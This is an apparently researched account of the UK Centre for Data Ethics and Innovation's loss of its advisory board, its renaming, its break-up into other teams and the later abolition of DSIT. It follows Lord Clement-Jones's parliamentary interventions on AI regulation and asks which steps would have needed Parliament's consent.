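The advisory board was the only part of the Centre that brought in people from outside government. Ministers appointed its last members in 2021, when they gave the Centre the job of putting government policy into practice. In 2023 the Centre moved from DCMS to the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and the members' terms ended that September.

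### The end of the board

Computer Weekly's *UK government quietly disbands data ethics advisory board* reported that the government had not publicly announced the board's closure. The Centre did publish a farewell blog post on 26 September, *Championing responsible innovation* (2023), which thanked the members and promised to keep seeking expert views "in an agile way". Ministers had begun looking for a permanent chair in 2021, but the board had another interim chair, Professor Neil Lawrence, when it closed.

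The Bishop of Oxford, who had sat on both the 2018 committee and the Centre's first board, asked the government what had happened. Viscount Camrose, a DSIT minister, replied on 17 October that the members had been on fixed terms and that the Centre would now draw on "a broader pool of expertise from across" the department (Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford asks about Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2023)). That pool might include outsiders the department consults, but nobody in it would have a seat on a board or a chair's standing to criticise a minister in public.

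Camrose was right that fixed terms end, and the government dismissed no one early, but it chose not to appoint successors. Roger Taylor said in 2019 that the Centre's independence rested on its board members. From September 2023 the Centre had no board members and consisted of civil servants working for a minister. Losing the board did more to end the Centre's independence than the later change of name.

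Professor Marion Oswald, one of the departing members, wrote in the farewell that governments need "expert, constructive, critical friends" and hoped the Centre would keep "its distinct identity". Another former member, quoted anonymously by The Next Web (2023), thought the Prime Minister's office was now mainly interested in existential risks from AI. Rishi Sunak's government had set up a taskforce that April to work on the most advanced models, while the Centre dealt with the everyday use of data and AI.

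Lord Clement-Jones had praised the first board in 2018, but no statement by him on the end of the board has come to light.

### A new name in February 2024

The government renamed the Centre the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (RTA) on 6 February 2024. Its notice, *The CDEI is now the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2024), says the new name would "more accurately reflect its mission" of developing tools and techniques for adopting AI responsibly. It calls the unit a "directorate", the usual word for a division of a department.

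Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State, explained the change in a statement to Parliament on the government's AI white paper. UKAuthority reported that she also dropped the name of the Office for AI in the statement, because AI had become central to the whole department's work. The 2018 committee had divided its plan for AI among four bodies, and two of them had now lost their names. Donelan argued that "legislating too soon could stifle innovation", though she expected AI to need legislation eventually.

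The government had a fair case for the new name. The Centre had spent more than two years helping organisations to use AI, so a name that presented it as an ethics body was misleading. Ministers also maintained that nothing else had changed. Ian Murray, a minister in the next government, repeated this in a written answer of October 2025, saying that the remit "did not change" with the rebrand, although the functions had "evolved" since 2018. His answer appears in Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2025). Both statements can be true, because ministers had already changed the Centre's main role in September 2021 and the new name reflected that decision.

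The Committee on Standards in Public Life (CSPL) had wanted the Centre to become an independent source of advice for regulators. When CSPL followed up its 2020 report, the government answered that the Centre's "primary role" was developing tools and techniques, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Public Standards*, CSPL's 2024 update. A new "central function within government" would monitor risks and help regulators coordinate, and the government had set aside £10 million to improve regulators' skills. The unit would still give regulators some help, and was working with the Information Commissioner's Office and the Equality and Human Rights Commission on the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports new ways of dealing with bias in AI.

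The update describes the government's approach as still "aligned" with the committee's recommendations. This is generous, since the new function would sit inside government. The committee set out to collect progress reports, not to assess the policy, but one regulator's reply is relevant to it. The committee wrote to 49 regulators and heard back from 25. Almost all of the 25 were reviewing how they worked because of AI, and three had changed nothing. One of the three, the Office of Rail and Road, said one reason was that it lacked "in-house skills or wider government contacts" to call on. The committee had hoped the Centre would provide that help.

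On 22 March 2024, six weeks after the renaming, Lord Clement-Jones spoke at the second reading of a private member's bill on AI regulation by Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer. In the speech, available in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill*, he said that policy had "started so well back in 2017", with help from his own committee, and had ended in "a minimalist approach to AI regulation". He agreed with another peer that it had "lost momentum".

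He was criticising the white paper, which set out principles for existing regulators to apply and gave them no new powers. He mentioned neither the Centre nor the RTA, and there is no known record of him objecting to the new name.

### "What teeth" did the unit have?

He criticised the renamed unit by name once, on 13 December 2024, for its lack of power. He was moving the second reading of his private member's bill, which he based on a Canadian directive. It would have required public authorities to assess the impact of their automated decision-making systems and to adopt transparency standards. To argue for it, he told peers that an algorithm at the Department for Work and Pensions had wrongly flagged 200,000 housing benefit claimants for possible fraud or error, and that the Home Office had dropped a tool for sorting visa applications after a legal challenge over racial bias (Parallel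 Parliament, *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill*, 2024).

His complaint about the unit concerned the algorithmic transparency standard, which the Centre had helped to develop. Public bodies had published six records when the standard was launched and, he believed, only three more since. He called progress "glacial" and asked "what teeth" the RTA and the Central Digital and Data Office had to make departments use the standard.

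The unit had no legal powers of its own. The previous government had announced that the standard would be mandatory for departments, but this was only a policy, and a department that published nothing faced no legal penalty. Putting the unit on a statutory footing would not by itself have changed this. Lord Clement-Jones's bill instead put the duty directly on public authorities.

At third reading on 7 February 2025 Lord Leong, for the government, reported that departments had added 14 records in December and another ten the week before the debate. Twenty-four new records in about two months, after nine in more than two years, is good evidence that pressure from ministers can work without an Act, but weaker evidence that the pressure will last. Lord Clement-Jones still thought the standard had "considerable gaps", including the lack of a requirement for human oversight. He also said it did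 not cover local authorities, though Leong listed them among the bodies it was aimed at. Clement-Jones told peers that he wanted the government to go further, "but time will tell". The Lords passed the bill and sent it to the Commons.

### Dividing up the unit

By then the unit had gone. On 22 January 2025 the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit announced in a blog post, *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology*, that other DSIT teams were taking over its work and that the blog would close. The department wanted its specialists close to the people introducing AI and digital technology. This is a reasonable way to organise practical work, because someone who knows how to test a system for bias is probably more useful in the team building it than in a separate unit that the team may never consult.

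Murray confirmed on 20 October 2025 where the unit's work had gone (Parallel Parliament, *Innovation*, 2025). An enlarged Government Digital Service (GDS) took the public sector work on responsible use of AI and data, algorithmic transparency and technologies that protect privacy. The AI Opportunities Unit took the work on AI assurance in the wider economy, along with the Manchester Prize, a government competition for AI projects. The researchers who studied public attitudes joined the Digital Inclusion team.

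He gave the staff figures the next day, in Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2025). The RTA had about 32.9 full-time equivalent staff at the end of the 2023–24 financial year. He had no figure for a year earlier, because the Centre was still part of DCMS then. He also gave no figure for the people doing the same work in 2025. He said there was "no direct equivalence" between the unit's functions and those of GDS, which is hard to reconcile with his answer the day before. Perhaps he meant that GDS had mixed the unit's work with its own and could no longer count it separately. If so, nobody outside the department can tell whether the work has grown or shrunk since the unit closed.

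In its last post, the unit also promised that GDS would set up a Responsible AI Advisory Panel. Sixteen months after letting the board lapse, the government had thus decided to have a standing panel of advisers again, this time attached to a delivery team.

Lord Clement-Jones mentioned the enlarged GDS in his speech of 7 February 2025. "We are now told that a new chapter begins," he said, and he asked how transparent and accountable the new technology would be. He did not mention the RTA's closure two weeks earlier, and no comment by him on it has been found elsewhere.

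### The department goes as well

In July 2026 a new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT. Lord Clement-Jones obtained an urgent question in the Lords on 21 July. According to Lords Whips' *Oral Questions* (2026), it covered the effects of the abolition on the AI Safety Institute (by then officially the AI Security Institute), which tests advanced models; the Sovereign AI Fund; GDS; and UK Research and Innovation, which funds research.

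In Hansard's *Lords Chamber* (2026), Lord Clement-Jones says that many peers had welcomed DSIT and the focus it brought. He asks how the government will keep that focus and "Which single department will own AI safety and regulation?" His committee had similarly asked in 2018 which Cabinet minister was responsible for AI policy.

Baroness Anderson of Stoke-on-Trent, the minister, did not name a department. She argued that keeping science and AI in a separate department had let other departments neglect them. The AI Security Institute would join the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, and a minister for AI would attend Cabinet. The research funder and the Sovereign AI Fund would go to a new business department, and GDS would go to DCMS.

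The move returned the Centre's former work on algorithmic transparency to the department where the Centre had started. In Computer Weekly's *The departmental deckchairs have been shuffled*, one of Lord Clement-Jones's fellow peers thought the move would weaken GDS, which had been able to impose standards on other departments because it sat near the centre of government. Lord Holmes made the same criticism in *Digital and Technology Policy* and also objected that one office would now both test AI and promote its use across government.

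Lord Clement-Jones asked in 2022 for compliance "at the highest level" of government, which suggests he would agree with their arguments about GDS, but in July 2026 he asked only what the changes would mean for it. Two weeks later the Commons science committee was still asking ministers where DSIT's teams would go, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* (2026).

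### Which steps would have needed Parliament's consent?

If Parliament had passed the promised Act in 2020, the protection it offered would have depended on what it contained. A useful model is the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, the fertility regulator that both Matt Hancock and Lord Stevenson cited as an example in 2018. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 creates the Authority by name, lists its functions and requires it to have a chair and other members, whom the Secretary of State appoints.

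Under an Act like that, ministers could still have let every board member's term run out in September 2023 and appointed more agreeable replacements, but they would have needed Parliament to change the law before they could do without a board.

Ministers would have needed legislation for the new name only if they wanted to change the Centre's legal title. A public body can use a different name on its website and letterhead, so an Act would have done little to prevent the renaming, which was the least important of the changes.

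It is harder to judge whether an Act would have prevented the Centre's change of role in 2021. An Act that required the Centre to review the regulation of AI and report to Parliament would have preserved those duties. If the Act had only repeated the 2018 terms of reference, ministers could have changed the role without breaching it, because identifying good practice was already one of the Centre's three jobs and they could have asked for more of it.

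A statute would have made the biggest difference in January 2025, when DSIT closed the RTA by reassigning its staff and publishing a blog post. Closing a statutory body would have required a new Act or an order under an existing one.

An Act would not have saved DSIT, because Prime Ministers decide how to arrange departments, and statutory bodies move with them. UK Research and Innovation, which was created by an Act of 2017, changed departments in the same reorganisation as GDS.

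The fertility regulator's history shows how much the need for Parliament's consent can protect a public body. In 2010 the coalition government proposed to abolish the regulator and transfer its functions to other regulators. Parliament allowed ministers to transfer the functions by order if both Houses approved. Ministers consulted, met strong opposition and dropped the plan in January 2013. But the regulator licenses clinics and embryo research, so someone would have had to take over its legal work. Fewer people would have depended on an advisory Centre, and it would probably have had fewer defenders.

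Other statutory bodies have fared worse. In August 2010 the government announced that it would abolish the Audit Commission, which oversaw the auditing of English councils. This required an Act, and the Commission closed in 2015. The Equality and Human Rights Commission survived, but its annual budget fell from about £70 million in 2007 to under £20 million by 2019. The Centre had a staff of about 33, so a smaller cut would have been enough to make it useless. An Act would have given it time and a debate before it could be abolished, but most other things would still have depended on ministers.

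### The AI body he supports now

In 2018 Lord Clement-Jones and his committee wanted existing regulators to stay in charge, with the Centre advising. By March 2024 he was supporting Lord Holmes's bill, under which the government would create an AI Authority to monitor the use and regulation of AI (SCL, *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill has first reading in the House of Lords*, 2023). He singled out the Authority's duty to look for gaps in regulation, a task the 2018 committee had given to the Office for AI and the Centre.

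He called the bill "a really good start" but wanted more than an authority that only looked for gaps could deliver. He thought AI needed rules for all sectors, scaled to the risk, with further rules for particular sectors such as financial services. The rules would apply to those who develop AI and those who adopt it, and would rest on common standards for assessing risk, auditing systems and monitoring them. People harmed by AI would be able to seek redress.

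Lord Holmes again raised the case for a cross-sector bill in a short debate on 4 June 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Lord Clement-Jones complained that Labour had promised binding regulation in 2024 and dropped it without explanation. He cited the Ada Lovelace Institute's finding that 89% of the public support an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. He asked the minister for a "cross-sector framework" but did not say whether a single regulator should run it. He also did not mention the Centre, which had ceased to exist well over a year earlier.

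Other speakers were more specific. Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, a former Lord Chief Justice, preferred a single regulator. Lord Harper, a Conservative, wanted a short Act requiring existing regulators to apply common principles. Baroness Harding asked for a commission like the Warnock committee, whose work in the 1980s preceded the fertility law.

Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher, came closest to the old argument about the Centre when he proposed making the AI Security Institute an independent statutory body. He warned that a future government could decide "overnight" to repurpose it or shut it down. In 2018, Darren Jones had said much the same about a data ethics board. The Institute has a stronger claim to protection than the Centre had, because AI companies let it test their models before release and might hesitate to do so if its future were in doubt. Lord Clement-Jones did not take up the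 proposal in his speech.

Baroness Lloyd of Effra, for the government, replied that most AI should be regulated where people use it, by regulators who already know their sectors. In January the government had asked 19 of them to publish plans for AI. Lord Holmes asked what would happen in a field with no competent regulator. Lord Clement-Jones had also raised this problem in 2024, when he complained that the white paper ignored the gaps between regulators.

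On 16 July, five days before the urgent question about DSIT, a peer who was probably Lord Clement-Jones asked whether Britain would follow Australia in adopting mandatory standards for AI. The minister answered that it was right to take "a context-specific regulatory approach". The transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) omits names, but the peer declared an interest as an adviser to the law firm DLA Piper on AI regulation and policy, as Lord Clement-Jones had done in June.
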